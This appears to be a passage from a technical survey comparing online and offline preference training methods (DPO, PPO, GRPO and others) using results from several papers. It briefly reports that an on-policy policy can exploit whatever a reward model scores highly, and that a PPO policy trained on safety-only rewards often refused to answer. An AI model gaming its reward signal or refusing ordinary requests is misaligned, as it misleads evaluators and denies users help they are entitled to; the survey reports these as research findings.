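The original dataset counts as close to the starting model because that model had been fine-tuned on both responses from every pair. Pairing responses from an early policy with responses from a late one gave a clearer contrast in quality, but this didn't help when both were far from the starting model. If at least one response came from the starting model, offline training could make a solid first improvement, much like the start of an online run.

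Tang and colleagues' results support the claim that moving the data away from the starting model hurts offline learning. This is slightly weaker than their own description of closeness to the starting model as a way to improve it. Neither of the close datasets was clearly better than the other, so there was no consistent gain over the original data. Their offline baseline was also unusually well matched to the policy. A developer who downloads pairs from unrelated models would start with a larger mismatch, so the gap with online training might be wider.

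The experiments have other limitations. The main policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters, and T5 was already old in 2024. The gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the experiments measure agreement with a simulated judge. Equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal computation, because online training requires training a preference model first and generating text throughout. Someone with a fixed computing budget might need to compare an online run with a longer or larger offline one, which these experiments don't do.

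### One judge and one extra round of collection

The comparison in *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to changing only how fresh the responses are. Every run used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with a single frozen reward model as judge. The fine-tuned starting model generated the offline data, and the current policy generated the on-policy data. Within each task, every run used the same total number of preferences. The table gives win rates against human reference text, averaged over three tasks (TL;DR, helpfulness and harmlessness) and three random seeds.

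| Loss | Offline | On-policy, fixed reference model | On-policy, moving reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.2% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| IPO | 80.1% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| SLiC | 82.6% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

With the loss, judge and reference model held constant, fresh responses added about 7 to 11 points to the win rate. This answers the main objection to Guo and colleagues' comparison, which is that their judge changed too. But the judge, a reward model, also determined the win rates. An on-policy run can exploit whatever the reward model scores highly, and the evaluation would count this as an improvement, so some of the gain might disappear if people did the grading.

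The last column is BPO, which replaces the fixed reference model with the model that generated the current data. The policy then stays close to its recent version but can move further from the starting model over the run. This made training unstable, and Xu and colleagues had to train and merge five sets of small add-on weights (LoRA adapters) to keep the policy from deteriorating. DPO still did worse than BPO when they gave it a much better fixed reference model, so the benefit didn't come simply from a high-quality reference.

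With human labellers in mind, Xu and colleagues also tried collecting the same total number of labels in fewer rounds. With two rounds, the starting model generates the first half of the pairs and the half-trained policy generates the rest. This gave a win rate of 80.2% on TL;DR, compared with 72.0% for offline DPO, and 89.1% on helpfulness, compared with 82.2%.

Training in two rounds takes only one extra collection phase, but it also updates the reference model at the halfway point, so the 8-point gain on TL;DR isn't purely an effect of feedback. On-policy DPO with a fixed reference model collected new pairs at every step and reached only 77.2% on the same task. If fresher responses explained the whole gain, this run should have done at least as well as the two-round run, since it collected pairs hundreds of times instead of twice. On helpfulness, the fixed-reference run reached 90.6%,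 slightly above the two-round result, so new responses could explain much more of the gain there.

### Stored data sometimes wins on newer models

The experiments from 2024 used small models and suggested that a policy's own responses are always better training data than stored ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested this with DPO on three models. Their prompts and stored responses came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used the same preference model, PairRM, to label both the stored responses and the policy's own, so neither set had the advantage of a better judge.

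Each model went through two rounds of training, in every combination of stored and self-generated data. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers and corrects for length.

| Model | Round 1, stored data | Round 1, own responses | Round 2, stored data after stored data | Round 2, own responses after stored data |
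|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

For Llama-3, its own responses were about three times as effective as stored ones in the first round, and two rounds of them gave the best final result, 44.5%. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from stored data as from its own responses in the first round. Its own responses became the better choice in the second round, but only if the first had used stored data. The Phi-2 results also favour stored data, but that model's score never rose above 6.5%, so they are weak evidence about other models.

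Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of alignment. In the "preference injection" stage, a model needs varied responses to learn the judge's preferences. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it has already roughly learned them, and high-quality responses help more. On this account, Llama-3 was in the later stage from the start, while Zephyr reached it after a round of training on stored data.

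The account is reasonable, but it would be circular if it rested on these results alone, because the stage is inferred from which data worked better. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a separate measurement, which estimates whether the stored responses or the policy's own are closer to the text that the judge prefers. A simpler version of the idea is that a weak model's two attempts may both be bad, and then even a perfect judge can only choose the less bad one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through extensive post-training, whereas the Zephyr checkpoint had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

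### Quality against on-policy sampling

The quality of the chosen responses could then matter more than their source. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached roughly this conclusion in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 project. They scored five responses to each prompt with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, which let them vary the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately.

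The starting model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2. After DPO training on UltraFeedback with the worst response always rejected, it scored 25.8 when the chosen responses were low quality and 36.5 when they were the best available. When the best response was always chosen, the score ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5, depending on which response was rejected. Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues measured these effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

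They also ran a kind of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. This scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8 from plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The mathematics suggests why. When $\beta m$ is small, DPO's coefficients are about $+\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$. The rejected responses are ordinary samples from the policy, and the log-likelihood gradient averages to zero over such samples, so their push largely cancels. What remains is

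$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

plus a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model. Here $\pi^*$ is whatever wrote the chosen responses. Apart from the constant, this is the supervised fine-tuning update.

Pan and colleagues' result covers the case where a better source supplies all the good answers in advance, so it doesn't show that online DPO in general is just supervised fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' version, the policy writes both responses and the judge decides which one to reject. The rejected response is the loser of a comparison rather than an ordinary sample, so the cancellation doesn't happen.

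Nor do their results show that on-policy data is unimportant. They replaced part of the stored data with pairs whose rejected response came from the policy:

| Quality of the chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

Making 10% of the data on-policy added almost 5 points when the chosen responses were good, a large effect for so little data, and about 2 points when they were poor. On-policy data therefore seems to amplify good data more than it compensates for bad data. But it lowered the high-quality run's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful, from 58.6 to 56.7. Pan and colleagues didn't go beyond 20% on-policy data, citing earlier reports of instability, so they never compared their best stored data with fully on-policy training.

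These findings seem to clash with Tang and colleagues', who got almost nothing from high-quality stored data. Part of the explanation may be that Tang and colleagues improved both sides of each pair. According to Pan and colleagues, if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

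If the same strong policy writes both responses, its general superiority over the starting model appears in both distributions and cancels out, so the ratio contains only the differences between its better and worse attempts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also got poor results with pairs that matched an earlier policy against a later one, where the later one should have won more often. Their policies were also about a tenth of the size and were trained with IPO.

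*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offers evidence in favour of on-policy sampling. It trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on responses from another model, aya-3B, and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often stayed flat or fell slightly. When trained on its own responses, EuroLLM-9B had improved in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to the responses coming from another model rather than to their quality, on the grounds that the effect appears whichever model supplies them.

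Quality could still be a cause, because a model a third of EuroLLM-9B's size may have written worse responses. Separating the two explanations would require stored responses from another model that the judge rates at least as highly as EuroLLM's own.

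## Experiments that change the algorithm, or both

Papers that report PPO beating DPO often compare online PPO with offline DPO, the usual form of each. The winning policy was then trained with a different algorithm and on fresher responses, so the result can't show which of the two helped. To find out, researchers also have to run DPO online or PPO offline.

### What four runs can show

Suppose again that live feedback raises DPO's win rate from 50% to 60% and GRPO's from 45% to 70%.

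| | Stored feedback | Live feedback | Gain from live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| GRPO | 45 | 70 | +25 |
| GRPO minus DPO | −5 | +10 | +15 |

A team that runs only offline DPO and online GRPO sees a 20-point lead for GRPO. If it then runs online DPO, it can attribute 10 points of the lead to going online and 10 to changing the algorithm. If it runs offline GRPO instead, it finds that changing the algorithm lowered the score by 5 points and going online raised it by 25. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because going online helps GRPO more than it helps DPO.

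The +15 in the corner is the interaction, which measures how much the benefit of live feedback depends on the algorithm. If it were zero, the two calculations would give the same effect for the algorithm. Three runs are enough for one of the calculations, but measuring the interaction takes all four.

The 20-point lead alone does not separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of live feedback. Online DPO might also have scored 70%, which would mean the algorithm added nothing to live feedback, or it might have stayed at 50%, which would mean going online did nothing for DPO.

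### Online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues, whose semi-online runs vary how often the generating model gets new weights, ran experiments in three of the four cells on two kinds of task. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On mathematics, a program checked each final answer against a reference. DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect solution picked at random, skipping problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong. Instruction following had no right answer to check, so a frozen reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored responses to 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt, while GRPO used the scores themselves.

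This design avoids some problems of earlier comparisons. Every run on a task used the same judge. The starting model wrote the offline responses, so the data matched the policy at the start of training.

| Test | Starting model | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Online GRPO | Online minus offline DPO | GRPO minus online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 | +5.0 | −0.6 |
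| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 38.8 | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| AMC23 | 23.7 | 28.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, graded by GPT-4 | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 | +29.9 | −7.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, graded by GPT-4o | 32.0 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 59.1 | +23.4 | −3.7 |
| Arena-Hard, graded by GPT-4 | 21.3 | 38.3 | 60.1 | 55.0 | +21.8 | −5.1 |
| Arena-Hard, graded by GPT-4o | 27.8 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 | +12.2 | +3.9 |

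(The paper's main table for instruction following seems to have two column headings swapped. The scores here follow another of its tables, which repeats some of them under different headings.)

On every test, moving from offline to online DPO changed the score at least three times as much as replacing online DPO with GRPO. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as grader, GRPO scored 22 points higher than offline DPO but 7.9 points lower than online DPO. Without the online DPO result, a reader could easily have credited the 22-point lead to the change of algorithm rather than to online training.

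The differences between online DPO and GRPO are within the reported errors on Math500 (about 1.2 points) and AMC23 (about 5 points). On AMC23, even the gain from training online instead of offline is smaller than the errors. On NuminaMath, online DPO has a small lead of 0.8 points, slightly more than the errors of 0.5. These errors come from sampling 50 solutions per problem, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs. The differences on instruction following are larger, but their direction depends on the test and the grader. Online DPO scores higher in three of the four comparisons, and GRPO scores higher on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o is the grader.

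**The missing cell is offline GRPO.** Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on fresh responses and left the rest to future work, because they knew of no proof that GRPO's correction for older responses is valid. The proof for PPO relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

Without a result for offline GRPO, nobody can calculate the interaction. On Math500, it would be zero if offline GRPO scored 53.1. If offline GRPO scored 47.4, no better than the starting model, online training would add 10.7 points for GRPO and only 5.0 for DPO. The results therefore support the claim that the choice between DPO and GRPO matters little in online training, but they don't show how the two would compare on stored data.

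### How even the comparison was

Lanchantin and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and other optimizer settings for all the runs on a task. They found that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and that increasing Adam's epsilon, an optimizer setting that damps updates when gradients are small, made it more stable. On mathematics they used the larger epsilon for GRPO too. A larger epsilon also slows learning, so GRPO may have learned more slowly because of a change that only DPO needed.

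The team tuned GRPO as well. It scored 55.7 on Math500 with 4 responses per group, 58.1 with 8, and 57.6 with 12. The table above uses the result for 8. If the team had tried only 4, online DPO would have seemed to lead by 3 points, so the group size mattered more than the choice between the algorithms. The team also removed GRPO's division by response length, which had made training less stable.

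The mathematics results are harder to interpret because the reference model stayed fixed in offline DPO but moved along with the generating model in online DPO. The 5-point gain on Math500 therefore combines the effects of fresh responses and a moving reference model, which had raised scores by itself in the BPO experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues moved the reference because online runs with a fixed one were more likely to collapse into very short answers. On instruction following, the reference stayed fixed in every run and DPO used the same $\beta$ throughout, so the gains of 12 to 30 points there are a cleaner measure of the effect of fresh responses.

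Moving the reference also brings DPO very close to GRPO. If the reference becomes a copy of the policy before every update, the log-ratio margin $m$ is always zero when DPO computes its gradient. The coefficients are then always $+\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$, or +0.05 and −0.05 at the $\beta$ of 0.1 used here. DPO therefore loses its usual weighting, which fades as the policy learns a pair. Each update pushes the policy towards a correct solution and away from an incorrect one with fixed weight, which is roughly what GRPO does with a group of two. The mathematics experiment, which ended in a near-tie, therefore compared two very similar update rules. The algorithms differed more on instruction following, where DPO kept its fixed reference and its weighting.

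Two other changes to the loss made no substantial difference on mathematics. One paired every correct solution with every incorrect one instead of using a single random pair, and the other added the GRPO loss to that version. All these results come from one starting model with 8 billion parameters.

### How fresh the responses need to be

DPO ran at several points between offline and fully online. The table shows how often the trainer copied new weights to the generating model.

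| New weights for the generating model | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | Not reported | Not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

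On the mathematics benchmark Math500, copying the weights every 100 updates worked as well as copying them after every update, even though only one update in a hundred used on-policy responses by the strict definition. Offline training seems to do worse mostly because it never refreshes the responses.

For instruction following, the generating model had to be updated more often. The training set had only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so the same generating model would have gone through all of them about three times in 100 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues found this too unstable with their settings. Copying the trained weights to the generating model every 10 updates gave almost the full benefit on AlpacaEval, but less than half on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as grader. They describe semi-online and online training as similar overall, which is fair for most of the scores but not for this Arena-Hard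 result.

Semi-online training is attractive because the generating model can answer all the prompts for an interval in parallel, without waiting for the trainer. Its results also show that "offline" is an imprecise label, since two runs that both train mostly on old responses can differ by 5 points on Math500.

One side effect of training also seemed to depend on the setting. On mathematics, the entropy of the policy's next-token predictions (a measure of how varied they are) fell sharply in the semi-online and online runs, with both DPO and GRPO. It did not fall in the offline run, but the team measured entropy on the generated responses, which in that run came from the unchanged starting model. The offline policy could therefore have lost just as much variety without the measurement detecting it.

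### PPO and DPO in 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early comparison, also covers three of the four cells, with offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. (This is a different group from the one behind BPO.) In the iterative DPO runs, a learned reward model or a set of tests labelled each round's responses.

The experiments used four datasets. HH-RLHF covers general dialogue, and SafeRLHF covers safe and helpful answers. A learned reward model scored the responses for both. APPS and CodeContest contain programming problems with test cases that show whether a program works.

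| Measure | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | Iterative minus offline DPO | PPO minus iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 | +0.067 | +0.040 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 71.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% | +28.1 | −0.3 |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −1.62 | −2.96 | +4.47 | −1.34 | +7.43 |
| CodeContest, problems solved | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% | +3.2 | +19.2 |

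The dialogue models were Llama-2-7B, and the CodeContest model was Code Llama 34B. The runs in the SafeRLHF rows started from the same model, which had already been fine-tuned on safe responses.

New responses account for most of PPO's lead over offline DPO in dialogue, and essentially all of it in safety. But they did not improve helpfulness, and on CodeContest PPO's lead over iterative DPO was six times as large as the gain from iterating. The lead in dialogue is also less certain than the reward scores suggest. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it preferred PPO 36 times and iterative DPO 28 times, and called the rest ties. That difference could easily be chance. Human raters also preferred PPO more often, by 38% to 33%.

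The column comparing PPO with iterative DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. PPO sampled new responses from its policy for every batch, while iterative DPO on SafeRLHF got new ones in four rounds. On APPS, the base model often failed to produce a correct program in five attempts, so Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. They built the pairs for CodeContest in a similar way. PPO was therefore more online than iterative DPO, and some of its lead may come from that difference in setting.

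PPO also received more careful tuning. On introductory APPS problems with Code Llama 34B:

| Training | Problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% |
| PPO with normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| PPO with a larger batch as well | 42.3% |
| PPO with a slowly moving reference model as well | 44.4% |

These three changes raised PPO's score by 26.4 points, turning a 16.2-point deficit against iterative DPO into a 10.2-point lead. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes and values of $\beta$ for DPO. Changing $\beta$ made little difference, so a bad choice of $\beta$ is unlikely to explain the gap. However, they tried only one learning rate, and they limited DPO to one pass over the programming data because its performance was deteriorating.

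Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO and GRPO performed almost equally well on another checkable task, which makes it doubtful that DPO is inherently bad at such tasks. However, mathematics and programming could still differ, and their DPO used fresher responses and settings chosen to prevent collapse.

Xu and colleagues completed one two-by-two grid, varying the algorithm and the starting model instead of the feedback setting. They trained Code Llama 13B on APPS, starting from either the pretrained model or a version fine-tuned on the task. Fine-tuning brought the model closer to the stored preference data. The scores are averages over the three difficulty levels.

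| | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.24% | 12.8% | +12.6 |
| PPO | 13.8% | 15.1% | +1.3 |

PPO leads DPO by 13.6 points when training starts from the pretrained model but by only 2.3 when it starts from the fine-tuned one, an interaction of about 11 points. The size of PPO's lead therefore depends on how far the starting model is from the stored data. That distance affects PPO less because PPO trains on responses generated by its own policy.

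### How much the data matters

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied both the algorithm and the preference data to compare their effects. They started from Tulu 2 13B, an open model, and gave both algorithms the same labelled pairs. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on them. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

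| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

Changing the dataset moved the score by up to 6.3 points with either algorithm, while PPO led DPO by an average of 0.7 points. Each dataset had about 61,000 pairs except Chatbot Arena, which had about 20,000. Even without it, scores differed between datasets by up to 4.3 points under DPO and 4.9 under PPO. Across all 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tested with DPO, scores varied by 9.5 points.

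Ivison and colleagues tuned DPO and PPO more evenly than Xu and colleagues did. The pilot runs covered three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and four penalty strengths and several batch sizes for PPO. PPO still used far more computing time, since generating responses took more than 95% of its training time.

PPO's 0.7-point lead still combines the effects of the algorithm and the setting, because there was no online DPO run. These could be two small effects or two larger ones that nearly cancel. The difference also varied by skill. On average, PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.3 points better at safety, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may account for some of their advantage in reasoning.

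Improving the reward model had a similarly small effect on the average score. With UltraFeedback, replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one raised PPO's average from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger reward model was clearly better at picking the best of 16 responses, but the trained policy improved substantially only on GSM8K, from 53% to 58%. When GSM8K's own training questions were used as prompts, the best model scored 62% on it, up from 46% before preference training.

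Prompts can also do harm. In a second set of runs based on Llama 3 8B, PPO with the large reward model scored 65.8, and changing the mixture of prompts to include more mathematics and coding lowered this to 58.9. DPO scored 64.1. (The paper's text describes DPO as the better algorithm on Llama 3, but its own scores show the opposite unless PPO uses the altered prompts.)

One of Ivison and colleagues' findings seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' evidence that the quality of the preferred responses matters most for DPO. Ivison and colleagues built subsets of UltraFeedback from the responses of strong, middling and weak models, and DPO's average scores were almost the same, at 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. But a subset from strong models has better rejected responses as well as better preferred ones, while Pan and colleagues varied the quality of each separately.

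The effects of data and algorithm are nearly additive in Ivison and colleagues' table, where PPO's lead over DPO is small and positive on every dataset. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on SafeRLHF, however, the ranking of the two algorithms depended on the data. With the pairs in which both responses were unsafe removed, PPO scored 5.88 for helpfulness and DPO 2.46. When the pairs in which both were safe were also removed, leaving only pairs that contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, PPO fell to −8.04 and DPO to −2.86. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model then scored responses only on safety, and PPO's policy often refused to answer.

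The choice of task and judge can have an even larger effect. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train one copy of their model only on mathematics and another only on user requests. The copy trained on mathematics scored 58.7 on Math500 and 36.2 on AlpacaEval (graded by GPT-4o). The copy trained on user requests scored 35.0 and 62.8, and its Math500 score was 12.4 points lower than before training. The differences between online DPO and GRPO are all much smaller.

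### Which algorithms are being compared

DPO, PPO and GRPO all lower the probability of some responses. The effect of the algorithm could be larger when the alternative never does this. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked how much depends on sampling from the policy and how much on a "negative gradient", their term for negative coefficients. Sorted this way, existing methods fill all four cells:

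| | No negative coefficients | Negative coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | Fine-tuning on the preferred responses, offline best-of-$N$ | DPO, IPO |
| Responses from the policy | ReST, online best-of-$N$ | PPO, REINFORCE |

(ReST is a form of repeated rejection sampling, and REINFORCE is basic policy gradient.)

The experiments compared representative methods on toy problems with a few possible choices, on synthetic language tasks, and on full-size language models with the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback data. A reward model trained on the stored preferences scored the on-policy responses, so the on-policy methods had no extra information about what people want.

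Methods with on-policy sampling or negative coefficients generally did better than methods with neither, and the two features had complementary benefits. Both mattered most when the reference model would rarely write the best responses. If the reference model already gave good responses a high probability, fine-tuning on stored preferred responses could be enough. This dependence on the problem may explain why earlier papers disagreed about whether RL is needed.

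These results are compatible with a near-tie between online DPO and GRPO, since both methods belong in the bottom-right cell. "The algorithm matters little" is a reasonable summary of that comparison, but not of the difference between DPO and plain fine-tuning on stored data.

The distinction between positive and negative coefficients is also less sharp when the responses are fresh. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes a method for learning from live AI rewards with a supervised-style loss. At every step:

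1. The current policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt, and the judge scores them.
2. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each one and normalizes the results, much as GRPO does.
3. It turns each advantage into a positive weight by exponentiating it. A second factor reduces the weight of responses that have become more likely than under the reference model.
4. After capping very large weights, it trains the policy on all the responses in proportion to their weights.

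Every coefficient is positive, even for the worst response. In the earlier group of 16 solutions, the 4 correct ones had advantages of +1.73 and the rest had −0.58. If the strength setting inside the exponential is 1, each correct solution gets a weight of about 5.7 at the first update and each incorrect one about 0.56, with an average of 1.8. Giving the same weight to all of a policy's own responses has no effect on average, so only the differences from 1.8 matter. These are about +3.8 and −1.3, the same 3-to-1 ratio as GRPO's coefficients.

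A supervised loss with no negative coefficients can thus push the policy in nearly the same direction as GRPO if the policy has just generated the responses. On stored data, the equal weights would no longer cancel, and the incorrect solutions could become more likely. This interaction between the algorithm and the setting follows from the mathematics alone.

### Algorithms and stale responses

Lanchantin and colleagues tested old responses only with DPO, so their results don't show whether GRPO would tolerate a delay of 100 updates equally well. Research on asynchronous training, where responses lag behind the policy, covers GRPO more fully. This approach is appealing because one unusually long answer no longer holds up a whole batch. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), whose illustration of it follows Noukhovitch and colleagues' *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024),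 describes the main difficulties as keeping training stable and preserving a useful learning signal.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO can't compute any advantage until every response in the group is finished. If seven responses take a minute and the eighth takes ten, the first seven are nine minutes old before training can use them, and the policy may have changed several times by then. DPO needs only two finished responses, though it has to wait for the rest if it chooses its pair from a larger group.

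The importance weights that correct for old responses cause another problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that with very stale data a few responses get enormous weights and dominate the updates of both GRPO and REINFORCE. They track this with the effective sample size, for which the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

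where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. If 64 responses have equal weights, the effective sample size is 64. If one of them has a weight of 21 and the rest have a weight of 1, it falls to 14, so the update is about as noisy as one from 14 responses. Huang and colleagues found that a collapse in this number reliably predicted noisy gradients on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Their method, VCPO, takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low and chooses the baseline that minimizes the noise. It remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old.

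DPO has no importance weights, so it avoids this source of noise. OAPL, the regression method from Ritter and colleagues, also avoids it, and it matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code while training on old responses. These results suggest that performance drops less with stale responses when the loss is designed to work with data from any source. Policy-gradient methods can also handle stale responses, but they need a correction such as clipping or VCPO. Tajwar and colleagues likewise found PPO more robust than REINFORCE when each response is used for several updates.

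The evidence for this interaction is still indirect, because the DPO and GRPO results come from different models, tasks and training systems. A direct test would train the same starting model with each algorithm, using the same judge, and refresh the responses every update, every 10 updates, every 100 updates or never, in separate runs. The GRPO run without refreshes would also supply the offline GRPO score missing from Lanchantin and colleagues' grid.

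## Why the source and timing of feedback can matter

Tang and colleagues' online policies did better than the offline ones even though the model that judged their responses was trained only on the stored pairs. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about preferences than its training data (a case of the data processing inequality), and sampling from the policy adds none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a reward model and sampling against it should then work better than fitting the policy to the pairs directly.

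One possible answer is that stored pairs leave much of the policy's behaviour unconstrained.

### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model writes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. If it writes 100 pairs for people to compare, there is an 82% chance that C never appears. The stored data then compares only A and B, and people usually prefer A. Here are two policies that DPO might produce:

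| | A | B | C | Odds of A over B | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.57 nats |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9 | 5.9 nats |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) On this data, the DPO loss depends only on the odds of A over B, so it is the same for both policies. But policy 2 nearly always writes C, which nobody has judged. The objective from which DPO is derived would penalize this heavily, but the loss is computed only from responses in the dataset.

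Policy 2 writes C nine times in ten, so sampling from it exposes the problem. Each C incurs a drift penalty of $\beta\ln 900$, or about $6.8\beta$, so an online run with a KL penalty would push the policy back towards the reference model. But new samples alone can't show whether C is a good answer. If a fixed reward model scores C too highly, on-policy training may reinforce C, and only new judgements can correct the score.

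DPO won't necessarily end up at policy 2. If each response had its own adjustable weight, training on A and B wouldn't change C's weight, and C would have a probability of about 0.06% once the odds reached 9. In a neural network the responses share weights, so training on A and B can also affect C, and the loss doesn't measure that effect.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a formal difference between offline contrastive methods, such as DPO and IPO, and online RLHF. By "online" they mean that the policy writes new responses and a reward model trained on stored preferences scores them. They use two coverage conditions. **Global coverage** requires that for every policy $\pi$,

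$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

"Every policy" includes policies that always write the same response, such as C, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. In the example, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is 1,000. For real text it is far larger. A 50-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 50% requires a constant of at least about $10^{15}$.

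**Local coverage** requires the same inequality to hold, with a constant $C_\varepsilon$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$. In the example, a policy within 0.57 nats can give C a probability of about 14% at most, so the constant falls from 1,000 to about 140.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{e}$, where $e$ is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the reference model's responses. The bound for RLHF has the same form, but with the local constant in place of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

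The argument that DPO needs global coverage uses a reference model that never writes C. If the rewards DPO learns for A and B are both 0.01 too low, then with $\beta = 0.1$ each response gets $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of its ideal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to C. Because the reference model gives C a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy's value under the original objective is minus infinity. A small error on the stored responses therefore doesn't rule out a terrible policy, although the example doesn't show that training will produce one.

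RLHF avoids this because it optimizes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. The trained policy must do at least as well as the reference model on the learned reward minus the penalty. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy can gain at most $2R'$ in average reward, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

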